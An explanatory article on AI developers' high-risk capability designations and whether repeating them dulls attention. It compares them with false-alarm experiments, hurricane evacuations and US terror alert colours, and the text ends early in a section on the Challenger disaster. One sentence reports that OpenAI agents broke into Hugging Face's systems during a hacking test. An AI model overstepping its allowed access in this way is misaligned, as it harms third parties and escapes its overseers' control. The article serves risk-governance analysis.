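# Do Repeated High-Risk Labels on AI Models Still Get Attention?

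## What a high-risk designation is and who is supposed to notice it

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one for dangerous abilities before they release it. They check, for instance, whether the model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon, or whether it could break into a well-defended computer system unaided. If the model has such an ability, or if the company cannot rule it out, the company publishes a designation, which is a statement that the model has reached a named risk threshold or will be treated as if it had. Each company sets its own thresholds in a document called a safety framework. The designation usually appears in the system card, a report published with the model that describes how it performed in safety tests.

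The practice is recent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted its first framework in September 2023 and has revised it several times. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, adopted its own framework in December 2023. In the second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. A month later, Anthropic applied a stricter tier of safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Since then, both companies have repeatedly given models elevated designations, meaning those at a tier that requires extra safeguards.

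It is less clear whether anyone still takes notice. People tend to respond less to a repeated signal, even a true one (habituation), and they trust a warner less after warnings that seemed false (the cry-wolf effect). Either tendency would lead people to scrutinize the tenth label less than the first. But the labels have spread to new kinds of danger and, in September 2026, reached a more severe tier, so a steady decline in attention is only a hypothesis.

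### From test to label

OpenAI begins with automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations. For each test, it sets in advance a score above which the model may have reached a threshold. If the scores leave doubt, it can order deep dives, which can be attack exercises by human experts, laboratory studies, or assessments by outside evaluators. Testers run the model on its strongest settings and use a version that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker would look for ways around the public version's refusals. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since better tools or prompts might draw out more.

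Scores can rise quickly. In a capture-the-flag exercise, where the contestant hacks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to OpenAI figures in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A score alone does not determine the label. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, weighs them alongside everything else it knows, including how much it trusts the tests. The panel can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deep dive.

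A Safeguards Report then lists the ways the harm could occur, the protection against each, how well the protections performed in tests, and the risk that remains. The panel recommends release, further testing or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The last step is publication, in which OpenAI promises to disclose the scope of its tests, the results in each risk area, its reasoning, and the safeguards for any model above the High threshold, but it reserves the right to redact. OpenAI can also amend the published card, as it did for its GPT-6 Astra model on 22 and 29 September, weeks after the release (OpenAI, 2026).

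In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI has since added checkpoints. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, describes a safety review that a model must pass at each step from research to employee use to public release.

Anthropic still publishes a system card with each model, but it now puts its fuller analysis in a Risk Report, published every three to six months. Internal experts draft the report, colleagues criticize it, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic must also consult when it changes its Responsible Scaling Policy. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival models are just as dangerous, the board and the Trust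 must approve the report. Outside review is required only when the Trust asks for it, or when the report covers models that could automate AI research and the public version omits information a researcher would need to judge the risk.

The people who decide on a label work for the company that will sell the model. That does not make the labels false, since a developer has a reason to withhold an elevated label, which brings cost and delay, as well as a reason to publicize it. But outsiders see only the company's judgement and some of the evidence, and they have little chance to check the label without asking for more.

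### What the tiers mean

Until April 2025, OpenAI's scale also had "low" and "medium" levels. The company dropped them because they played no part in its practical work, so a model now gets either an alarming label or none. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

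In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the subject, who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. The assistance is judged against the tools that existed in 2021. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. Before releasing a High model in either area, OpenAI must have strong security around it and effective safeguards against misuse. Before using a High cybersecurity model on a large scale inside the company, OpenAI must also protect against the model's own misbehaviour. A third area, the ability of AI to speed up AI research, also has High and Critical levels, but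 High requires only the security controls.

A model is Critical in biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the full engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. It is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The duties at this level begin during development. OpenAI committed to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

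That commitment has been less absolute in practice than its wording suggests. OpenAI may release a Critical model if it judges that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after the company declared the model Critical. In April 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, when Astra was already suspected of being Critical, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the revision as future work, although the company had by then paused some training and tightened its monitoring. To understand what a Critical designation requires of OpenAI, readers therefore need its announcements as well as the framework.

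Anthropic's original policy promised that if a model exceeded a given capability, stricter safeguards would follow. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls these promises if-then commitments. The safeguards were grouped into numbered levels, and Anthropic activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) in May 2025. ASL-3 covers filters that screen conversations for weapons content, controls on which trusted users may bypass the filters, constant searches for ways to defeat them, and security measures around the model. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has used the levels to describe protections already in place, and it no longer attaches a fixed list of controls to each future level of capability.

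The thresholds are now in a separate table. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers non-novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic promises to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections for such models. CB-2 covers novel weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists, who number perhaps in the hundreds. Anthropic revised this wording in May 2026. For models that reach CB-2, the company will extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses and share warnings about specific threats with policymakers.

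The same table lists a stricter standard for CB-2, under which even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to steal the model or reliably defeat its safeguards. Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry but does not commit to meeting it alone, arguing that the world may be less safe if one developer pauses while others continue. OpenAI similarly allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided that it says so publicly, adds no meaningful overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

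Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines them as levels at which, without mitigations, a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The laboratory sets them separately for areas such as weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and tests for an earlier warning point so that it has time to respond. When a model reaches a level, the company has to consider tighter security for the model and, where the danger is misuse, make a written case before general release that its safeguards are adequate. The terms are easy to confuse because Google calls every threshold "critical", while OpenAI uses the word only for its top tier.

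The companies also differ in what they commit to do at similar levels of severity. OpenAI's Critical tier in biology and Anthropic's CB-2 describe similar dangers, but OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified adequate safeguards, while Anthropic commits to widening its existing safeguards. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, compared the companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found shared features, including conditions for halting development, but cautioned that each policy reflects a distinct approach to managing risk.

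### Designations made as a precaution

Many elevated designations are precautionary, meaning that the developer cannot rule out that the model is dangerous but does not claim that it is. For example, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI stated that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Three weeks later, it repeated that statement almost word for word in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

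Under its framework, OpenAI begins work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before anyone has made a formal finding. The reasoning is that unneeded safeguards get in the way of legitimate users, but safeguards that arrive too late could lead to thousands of deaths.

A year without a disaster is weak evidence that a high-risk designation was mistaken. Suppose a company warns that a model without safeguards would double the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack, from 1% to 2%. If it is released that way, the chance of a year without an attack is 98% if the warning is right and 99% if it is wrong. Someone who gave the warning a 50% chance of being right should lower that only to 49.7% after such a year. Working safeguards weaken the evidence further, because they make an attack less likely even when the model is as dangerous as the company feared.

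By the same arithmetic, a developer can't credit its safeguards for a year without attacks, because there may have been nothing to prevent. Better tests can help settle the question. A controlled trial comparing novices who had the model with novices who did not could show that the model's help was trivial. The precautionary label would then have been factually wrong, although perhaps still reasonable when the company made it.

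Sometimes the doubt resolves quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. Twenty-five days later, it stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI again made the finding itself, but based it on a demonstrated ability. It has reported no comparable finding in its public statements about the two models that received biology designations in 2025, so a reader could easily take those designations for false alarms.

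### The designations so far

The table lists a selection of the elevated designations by OpenAI and Anthropic since May 2025. Both companies applied existing labels to other models in between, so the number of repeats is higher than the table shows. "First" means the first time a company used that tier in that domain.

| Date | Model | Domain | Label | Precautionary? | First or repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
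| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Yes | First |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Biology and chemistry | High | Yes | First |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5, reasoning version (OpenAI) | Biology and chemistry | High | Yes | Repeat |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Cybersecurity | High | Yes | First |
| By August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Cybersecurity | High | Not stated | Repeat |
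| 7 August 2026 | Astra, in development (OpenAI) | Cybersecurity | Possibly Critical | Yes | First |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra, released as GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Cybersecurity | Critical | No | First (confirms August) |
| 5 November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI) | Cybersecurity | Critical | Not stated | Repeat |

The source for the last row is a CNA news report, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. GPT-6 Cyber finds and exploits security flaws for a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI rated its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, High.

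Repeats are harder to count than the last column suggests, because OpenAI also issues forecasts. In June 2025 it warned that High capability in biology was approaching, a month before it gave ChatGPT agent the label. In December 2025 it told Axios that it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, two months before one did. Attentive readers have therefore already heard the warning once when the first label in a domain arrives. Forecasts give defenders time to prepare, but they also make the designation somewhat less novel.

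### Regulators, journalists and staff

OpenAI says it publishes designations to build trust with the public, governments and other developers. Three groups can act on the designations.

Regulators and other officials have the strongest tools. They can request the underlying test results, commission their own tests, question executives, open an investigation or, where the law allows, restrict a release. But their formal connection to the labels is weak. Companies write the frameworks themselves, and Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary. They also address some legal duties in separate documents. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the European Union's AI Act, OpenAI explains that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the computing power threshold that determines which models the law covers. Anthropic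 also keeps its policy separate from its compliance with California's frontier AI law. An official who sees the word "High" therefore still has to work out whether it has any legal meaning.

Journalists can report a label to people who will never open a system card. They can also compare one designation with the last, which no single card does. Axios did this in its December 2025 report, noting that OpenAI's biology warning in June had come before a High rating in July. Reporters can ask why a company repeated its wording or what new evidence supported a higher tier. But they depend on the developer, which chooses the date and the examples and sometimes offers the story as an exclusive, and they provide very little scrutiny if they report every label in the company's words.

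Employees have the most information and get it first. OpenAI employees may request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits on sensitive material. They may also report suspected violations, which the company promises to investigate. Anthropic promises to share the complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with all staff who hold regular clearance. Before July 2026, all of those staff were to receive the complete report; the company said it made the change because of its growth and the sensitivity of some material. Its staff can report breaches anonymously to more than one recipient, and the board receives a summary of the reports every quarter. Agreements with employees must not stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

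A high-risk label can have some effect even if nobody outside the company notices it. For example, when OpenAI decided on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be Critical, it began to monitor every use of the model with tools, which it had previously required only for training runs and evaluations. Outside attention matters more for checking whether the company set the threshold sensibly, tested honestly and kept its promises when that became difficult.

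### Five questions for each warning

To find out whether repetition wears attention down, one has to compare warnings that differ in subject, severity and period. The same five questions fit an AI designation, an evacuation order or an engineer's report of damage:

- Was the warning new or a repeat?
- Who reacted?
- How fast did they react?
- For how long did they keep reacting?
- Was the warning borne out?

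A high-risk label can be new because the danger, the tier or the source of the warning is new. GPT-6 Astra's label was the first Critical one, but it was also the latest in a series of cybersecurity labels. It also came several weeks after the Hugging Face breach, so any strong response to it might reflect the severity of the tier or the breach more than any effect of repetition. A fair test of habituation would compare labels with the same tier, domain and surrounding news, but real cases rarely match on all three.

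In the next three questions, attention means scrutiny that can be observed in press coverage, in official questions or orders, or in concerns that employees raise with superiors. Awareness is too hard to measure and proves too little, since an official can read a system card and do nothing. A regulator who does not respond to a third High label may have stopped paying attention, or may have checked the safeguards after the first one and found them sound. The speed and duration of scrutiny help to distinguish these explanations. Headlines that stop within a week differ from an inquiry that opens late and runs for months, even if both produce the same number of articles.

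The last question needs separate answers for the ability and the harm. A model may have the dangerous ability its developer feared while the harm never occurs, because the safeguards held or because nobody tried to cause it. For a precautionary designation, the accurate answer will often be "not known". An audience that reads this as "false" has begun to experience a cry-wolf effect even though there was no false alarm.

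## Repeated public warnings before AI: false-alarm experiments, evacuation orders and the US terror alert colours

Researchers have studied repeated warnings for decades, mainly for storms, faulty alarms and terrorism. Repetition can weaken a warning in at least three ways. People may stop noticing it (habituation) or stop trusting it after false alarms (the cry-wolf effect). The warning may also become so common that it no longer distinguishes one situation from another, and people then lose little by ignoring it.

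A siren in Carnation, a Washington State town of just over 2,000 people, illustrates both habituation and distrust. It warns residents if the dam upstream fails. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that for decades the siren sounded as a test every Wednesday at noon, and residents learned as children not to worry about a siren at that hour. The test was a familiar noise that called for no action, and it misled nobody.

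On a Tuesday in July 2020, a crew working on the system set off the siren by accident, and a loudspeaker message told residents that the dam had failed. Seven more false alarms followed over the next four years. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site on higher ground and nobody followed him. A resident who had tried to flee in 2020 told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. People had stopped paying attention to the Wednesday test even though it had never been wrong, but she distrusted the siren because of its false alarms. Critics who accuse AI companies of exaggerating danger to sell their models predict the same kind of distrust.

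Unlike habituation and distrust, which arise in an audience, normalization of deviance occurs inside the organization that has to decide what a danger signal means.

### A label that nearly every model carries

A label can also lose its value simply because too many safe models get it. Suppose 10% of new AI models are dangerous and developers label 95% of the dangerous ones. The chance that a labelled model is dangerous then depends on how many safe models are also labelled.

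If 5% of them do, then out of 1,000 models there are 100 dangerous ones, of which 95 carry the label, and 900 safe ones, of which 45 carry it. So 95 of the 140 labelled models are dangerous, or about 68%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts the calculation in one line:

P(dangerous | labelled) = (0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 0.68

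Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous and developers label 95 of them high-risk. If developers also label 5% of the safe models, 95 of the 140 labelled models are dangerous, about 68%, and a reader who started at 10% has a good reason to ask questions. If they label 90% of the safe models, 95 of the 905 labelled models are dangerous, about 10.5%, so the label raises the reader's estimate by only half a percentage point. The effect of a label depends on the ratio between the two labelling rates. It multiplies the odds of danger by 19 when the rates are 95% and 5%, but by about 1.06 when they are 95% and 90%.

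Under the looser practice, a missing label is more informative than a label. Only 95 models have no label, and 5 of them are dangerous. That is about 5%, half the starting rate.

The extra labels in the example are mistakes, but correct labels can also fail to distinguish between models. If every leading model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, then all of them are correctly labelled High in biology. The label may still be useful inside the company, where it triggers safeguards, but it doesn't help a journalist or regulator decide which model to examine first. To rank the models, they would need something that varies between them, such as test scores, a higher tier or the number of attacks that got past the safeguards.

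Paying less attention to such a label would be reasonable. Researchers call the share of alarms that prove true, 68% in the example, the alarm's predictive value. LeClerc's (2014) doctoral dissertation in psychology, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, reviewed earlier experiments on alarm systems. In one, users responded more slowly when an alarm's predictive value was lower. In another, users responded to roughly the same share of alarms as tended to be true, a pattern called probability matching. So a weak response to a very common label does not show that its readers have become careless.

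### False alarms in the laboratory

Much of the research on the cry-wolf effect goes back to Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, and his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). Breznitz threatened participants with painful shocks and then cancelled the threat. According to Nautilus, every false alarm reduced the credibility of the warnings. In other experiments, he varied the pace of the warnings and the probability of the threat, and gave participants ways to protect themselves, in one case under time pressure. He also tried to restore credibility by explaining what had caused the false alarms.

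These experiments isolate the effect well, but they differ from most real warnings because the person who issued the threat also withdrew it, so participants knew for certain that nothing was coming. A high-risk label on an AI model stays in place, and readers decide for themselves whether it was a false alarm.

If false alarms make people trust warnings less, reducing false alarms might restore that trust. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested this in an experiment that LeClerc had already described in detail in his dissertation. He recruited 388 students and analysed the results of 354, excluding those who gave outlying temperature estimates or salted the roads on every trial.

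Each student managed a road maintenance company for 60 nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 in virtual money, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. Salting therefore pays whenever the chance of frost is at least 20%, because a 20% chance of losing $5,000 costs $1,000 on average. A computer aid advised most of the students whether to salt, while a control group saw only the temperature forecast. LeClerc varied the number of false alarms by changing the chance of frost at which the aid recommended salting.

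| Aid recommends salt at a frost chance of | Recommendations in 60 nights | False alarms | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The compliance score compares the students with the control group, and a score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference on average. Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, consistent with the fable, but compliance rose only up to a point. Students with the 40% aid gave it the highest trust rating but acted as if they had received no advice. LeClerc suggested that the missed frosts may have discouraged them from following it. Missed frosts were also expensive. A student who always followed the 20% aid would have finished with $15,000, while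 one who always followed the 40% aid would have finished with nothing.

Some students also saw the probability of frost next to each recommendation, which helped more than cutting false alarms did. Among students whose aid had a 20% cut-off, those who saw the probability had a compliance score of 1.20, against 1.11 for those who did not. Their decisions cost an expected $991 a night, against $1,050. Their trust was also higher (2.83 against 2.42), though that difference was marginally significant. Raising the cut-off to 30% to reduce false alarms, without showing probabilities, made no significant difference to trust, compliance or decision quality.

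In all four settings, more than half of the recommendations were false alarms, so the experiment cannot show how people treat warnings that are usually right. It does suggest that people quickly stop following warnings that seem usually wrong. In an earlier version, 25 of the aid's 42 recommendations to salt were false alarms, and students followed its advice for an average of three nights before giving up on it. The best available policy for an aid with a 20% cut-off had a false-alarm rate of 64%, but students could not see that from the recommendations alone. AI developers' labels have a similar limitation. OpenAI's definition of High and Anthropic's of CB-1 give no probability of harm, so a reader cannot tell how often a well-judged label should be followed by no harm.

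People also lose trust in forecasts that miss dangers. Nautilus described an online experiment in which Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues gave participants ten seasonal forecasts and points to spend on protection. Participants spent less when the forecasts were prone to false alarms than when they were more accurate. When the forecasts often missed dangerous seasons, participants spent more, with or without a warning, because they no longer believed forecasts of a safe season. By the same logic, people might distrust a developer's unlabelled models if it had failed to label a dangerous one.

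### Evacuation orders for storms that missed

The false-alarm effect is harder to find outside the laboratory. In 1996, South Carolina's governor ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for two hurricanes, Bertha and then Fran, but both came ashore in North Carolina. When the order for Fran came, residents who had left for Bertha had already been through one evacuation that turned out to be unnecessary.

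*Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) presents a survey that Dow and Susan Cutter began less than two weeks after Hurricane Fran. Interviewers questioned 128 people in Hilton Head and 143 in Myrtle Beach at the entrances of large shops. Of the respondents, 42% had evacuated for Bertha and 60% for Fran, and 76% had made the same choice both times. Fran was the stronger storm, so the rise does not prove that the first evacuation left people just as willing to leave again, but a strong cry-wolf effect would have lowered the figure.

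Dow and Cutter also asked what people would do if another hurricane approached. About a third said they would leave, 48% said it would depend, and 21% said they would stay, though Dow's conclusions put that last share at almost a third. Only a few of those who would stay blamed earlier false alarms, although one complained that "Government leaders cried wolf too often". The largest group thought their homes were safe. Most of them, 81%, had not left for either storm, so their reluctance did not come from having evacuated for two near misses. Dow concluded that crying wolf had played only a minor role.

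Official orders had little influence, however. Only 6% to 8% of respondents named the governor's office as their most reliable source of information, against 15% to 18% for the Weather Channel, a cable station. Among those who said their next decision would depend on circumstances, fewer than 2% mentioned orders from the governor or local officials. Dow interpreted these answers as a significant loss of credibility for officials, though a single survey after both storms cannot show when the loss began. As in the salting experiment, trust and behaviour did not match, so people may keep acting on a danger after they have stopped relying on the official who announces it.

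South Carolina then had several more near misses. *South Carolina's Response to Hurricane Floyd* (Dow and Cutter, 2000) reports what 123 residents of Horry County, which includes Myrtle Beach, said they did in six storms over about three years.

| Storm | Date | Maximum wind (mph) | Evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertha | July 1996 | 115 | 38% |
| Fran | August–September 1996 | 121 | 46% |
| Bonnie | August 1998 | 115 | 44% |
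| Dennis | August–September 1999 | 104 | 17% |
| Floyd | September 1999 | 155 | 84% |
| Irene | October 1999 | 109 | 7% |

Officials had advised 63% of these people to evacuate at least five times and 19% more than ten times. Yet Floyd, the fifth storm in the table, had the highest evacuation rate, and the differences between storms follow wind speed fairly closely. If repetition alone determined how people responded, Floyd's rate should have been among the lowest. Irene is a possible exception, because fewer people left than for Dennis even though Irene's winds were slightly stronger. The Floyd evacuation had caused traffic jams in which 100 miles could take more than 15 hours, and some residents may not have wanted to repeat it a month later. But Irene had also weakened to a tropical storm by landfall, so its low rate is not clear evidence that the earlier evacuation made people less willing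 to leave.

People who agree to answer several surveys, as the panel did, are probably more interested in hurricanes than their neighbours. In a separate telephone survey, 62% of Horry County residents had evacuated for Hurricane Floyd, which was still higher than the panel's rate for any earlier storm.

During a hurricane, a third of the panel left the Weather Channel on all day and another third checked it every hour. These residents could judge each storm's strength and path for themselves instead of relying on an evacuation order whose wording barely changed from one storm to the next. Few people who read an AI developer's label have a second source that good, so the hurricane results may make the prospects for AI labels look better than they are.

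Research on other hazards is mixed. *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing note from the UCL Warning Research Centre, concluded that when a hazard has a high false-alarm ratio, warnings about it become less effective over time at prompting people to act in advance. But a 2015 literature review quoted in Nautilus reported that much of the research on hurricanes, tornadoes and floods "suggests no cry wolf effect".

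Tornado studies are divided in the same way. One linked a high regional rate of false alarms to more deaths and injuries. Another surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. It found that residents estimated false-alarm rates badly, and that those in areas with many false alarms were still among the most likely to take shelter.

An average that shows no change after a false alarm could hide a group that has stopped listening, because people can react in opposite ways. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent a warning of an incoming missile to phones across the state and took 38 minutes to send a correction. In a later survey, at least one respondent said he could never trust the agency again, while others said they would be better prepared for the next alert. Major and Atwood, in *Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen*,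 found a similar split after an earthquake prediction failed, with some people rating the news reports as more credible afterwards and others as less.

The reasons people give for staying also offer little support for the fable. After four hurricanes struck Florida in 2004, researchers asked residents why they had ignored evacuation orders. According to Governing magazine, the two main answers were that they had not expected the storm to hit their area and that they had thought their house would be safe if it did. The first answer may partly reflect distrust, since someone who has lived through several near misses has reason to expect another. In the Horry County panel, past experience was the second most common reason for staying during Floyd, but only 15 people answered that question.

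### Five colours and two settings

The public warning system that most resembles an AI developer's tiers is the Homeland Security Advisory System, which the United States used from 2002 to 2011 to express the risk of a terrorist attack. President George W. Bush created it on 12 March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks. The scale ran from green (low risk) through blue (guarded), yellow (elevated) and orange (high) to red (severe). *Homeland Security Advisory System*, a page for residents from the Columbus, Georgia Office of Homeland Security, explained that the colours reflected both the probability of an attack and its possible gravity, and that each level triggered specific actions by federal, state and local authorities. Each colour was therefore both a public signal and an instruction to officials, as an AI developer's elevated designation is.

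The system started at yellow. The Department of Homeland Security kept a dated list of every change, which shows that the government raised the whole country to orange five times, all between September 2002 and December 2003:

- 10 to 24 September 2002, around the first anniversary of the attacks
- 7 to 27 February 2003, after reports of plans against hotels and apartment buildings
- 17 March to 16 April 2003, as war with Iraq began
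- 20 to 30 May 2003, after bombings in Saudi Arabia
- 21 December 2003 to 9 January 2004, over the holidays

The five alerts lasted 93 days in total. The national colour was yellow for the remaining 97% of the system's life. It never dropped to blue or green, as the television station KVIA noted, and the government never raised the whole country to red.

After January 2004, the government changed the level only for particular industries or types of transport. It raised the financial sector in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington to orange in August 2004, and mass transit in July 2005. In August 2006 it put flights from Britain to the United States on red, the only use of that colour, and lowered them to orange three days later. It also raised all other commercial aviation to orange, and aviation stayed at that level. The Department of Homeland Security's web page *Homeland Security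 Advisory System* (2010) still showed orange for airlines and yellow for everyone else in November 2010.

By then travellers could learn almost nothing from either colour, because neither changed when one week was more dangerous than the last. The risk may still have justified both colours, since the government may have believed throughout those years that an attack on aviation was more likely than an attack on most other targets. For the country as a whole, the government used only two of the scale's five levels.

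The government's reasons for changing the alert level also varied in how informative they were. In August 2004 it raised the level to orange, citing what it called unusually specific information about where al-Qaeda wanted to strike. In July 2005, after bombings in London, it raised the transit level to orange as well, while stating that it had no specific, credible information about an imminent attack in the United States. The second alert was precautionary in much the same sense as many AI designations.

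Reviewers focused on how little the alerts told people to do. The Congressional Research Service report *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2008) listed vague warnings and a lack of specific protective measures for governments, companies and the public. Its other concerns were the cost of each change in alert level, the way warnings reached their audiences, and poor coordination with other federal warning systems.

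Later research supports the complaint about vagueness, though most of it concerns other countries. In *Underestimating terrorism threat*, de Vries, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz (2025) reviewed research on terrorism and weather alerts and found that people around the world had trouble understanding them. When British officials lowered their threat level from severe to substantial in May 2005, two months before the London bombings, many people thought they could be less alert, which officials had not intended. In Hong Kong, some of the 320 people interviewed about rainstorm warnings could not tell whether amber or red was worse. De Vries and colleagues argued that an unclear alert lets people assume the danger will fall on someone else. Their evidence for this is indirect, because the optimism they cite comes mostly from surveys about attacks in general, not from reactions to particular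 alerts.

The review recommended simple alerts that call for a specific action and follow a common international standard. AI developers have no common standard; for example, Google and OpenAI use "critical" differently.

In 2011 the department replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which it promised in *DHS Discontinues Color-Coded Alert System* would give "timely, detailed information" about threats. The new system has two levels. An elevated alert means that the government has credible information about a threat, but only in general terms about its timing and target. An imminent alert means that the threat is credible, specific and about to materialize. Every alert also has an expiry date, as Sacramento Ready's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)* explained, though the Secretary of Homeland Security can extend it. Colour warnings had continued until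 somebody decided to end them, whereas an alert like the airlines' four years of orange would have needed repeated renewal under the new system. Since 2015 the department has also issued bulletins about the general threat environment, which still allow it to give vaguer warnings.

This history does not show whether people paid less attention to the fifth orange alert than to the first. The reviewers complained about vagueness and cost, and the department's list of changes records what the government did, not how people responded. The main criticism of the colours is that they failed to distinguish one period from another. An AI developer could repeat that failure by applying the same High label to every new model for years.

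### Warnings that prevent what they predict

The same list of changes shows why it is hard to judge whether a warning system works. When the government lowered the level in September 2002, it cited the passing of the anniversary and the disruption of potential terrorist operations. When it lowered the level in February 2003, it cited the end of the Muslim pilgrimage season and its own counter-terrorism measures. No attack had occurred on American soil in either case, so an observer could conclude that the alert had worked or that there had never been a plot.

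The prevention problem is that the better a warning works, the more it looks like a false alarm. Suppose a government issues 100 alerts, 20 of them about real plots, and the extra security stops 18 of those plots. The public sees two attacks and 98 alerts followed by nothing. Someone who counts every quiet alert as a mistake will put the false-alarm rate at 98%, when the true rate is 80%. If the security had stopped all 20 plots, the apparent rate would be 100%.

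Evacuating a coast does not divert a hurricane, and salting a road does not change the temperature, so people can usually see afterwards whether the danger came. This makes false alarms easy to count, which is why researchers can study them. Terrorists, however, can give up a plan when they see more guards, and safeguards on an AI model can likewise deter or defeat someone who wants to misuse it. The findings on storms and salting therefore apply only in part to AI, because the studies measure how people react when they can see that a warning was wrong, while readers of an AI designation usually have to guess.

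Explaining the reason for a warning can help. A study of driver warning systems, cited by LeClerc, linked tolerance of false alarms to being able to recognize their cause. When the White House cited "the disruption of potential terrorist operations", the public had no way to check that cause. AI developers can do better by publishing what a model did in tests and which attacks the safeguards stopped.

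Warnings about unlikely events are hard to score. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a boy warns of a 5% chance of a wolf, and villagers who find no wolf call him an alarmist. One call without a wolf is almost no evidence against his figure. If the figure is right and the calls are independent, there is a 36% chance that 20 calls will produce no wolf. Sixty calls without a wolf would be much stronger evidence against it, because the chance of that is below 5%. The villagers can calculate this only because the boy gave a number and they can count his calls. OpenAI and Anthropic have issued far fewer than sixty precautionary designations, and they have not said what probability of harm each one implies.

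## How NASA came to accept damage it had first treated as a danger signal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. By then engineers had been finding damage to the seals in those joints for more than four years. The damage was real each time, unlike the false alarms that cause the cry-wolf effect. NASA's managers had studied it and decided that the shuttle could keep flying.

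The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this process the normalization of deviance. An organization finds that something departs from its own standard, examines it through meetings and calculations, signs off on the risk as tolerable and carries on, until the departure looks normal.

### Seals that hot gas was never meant to reach

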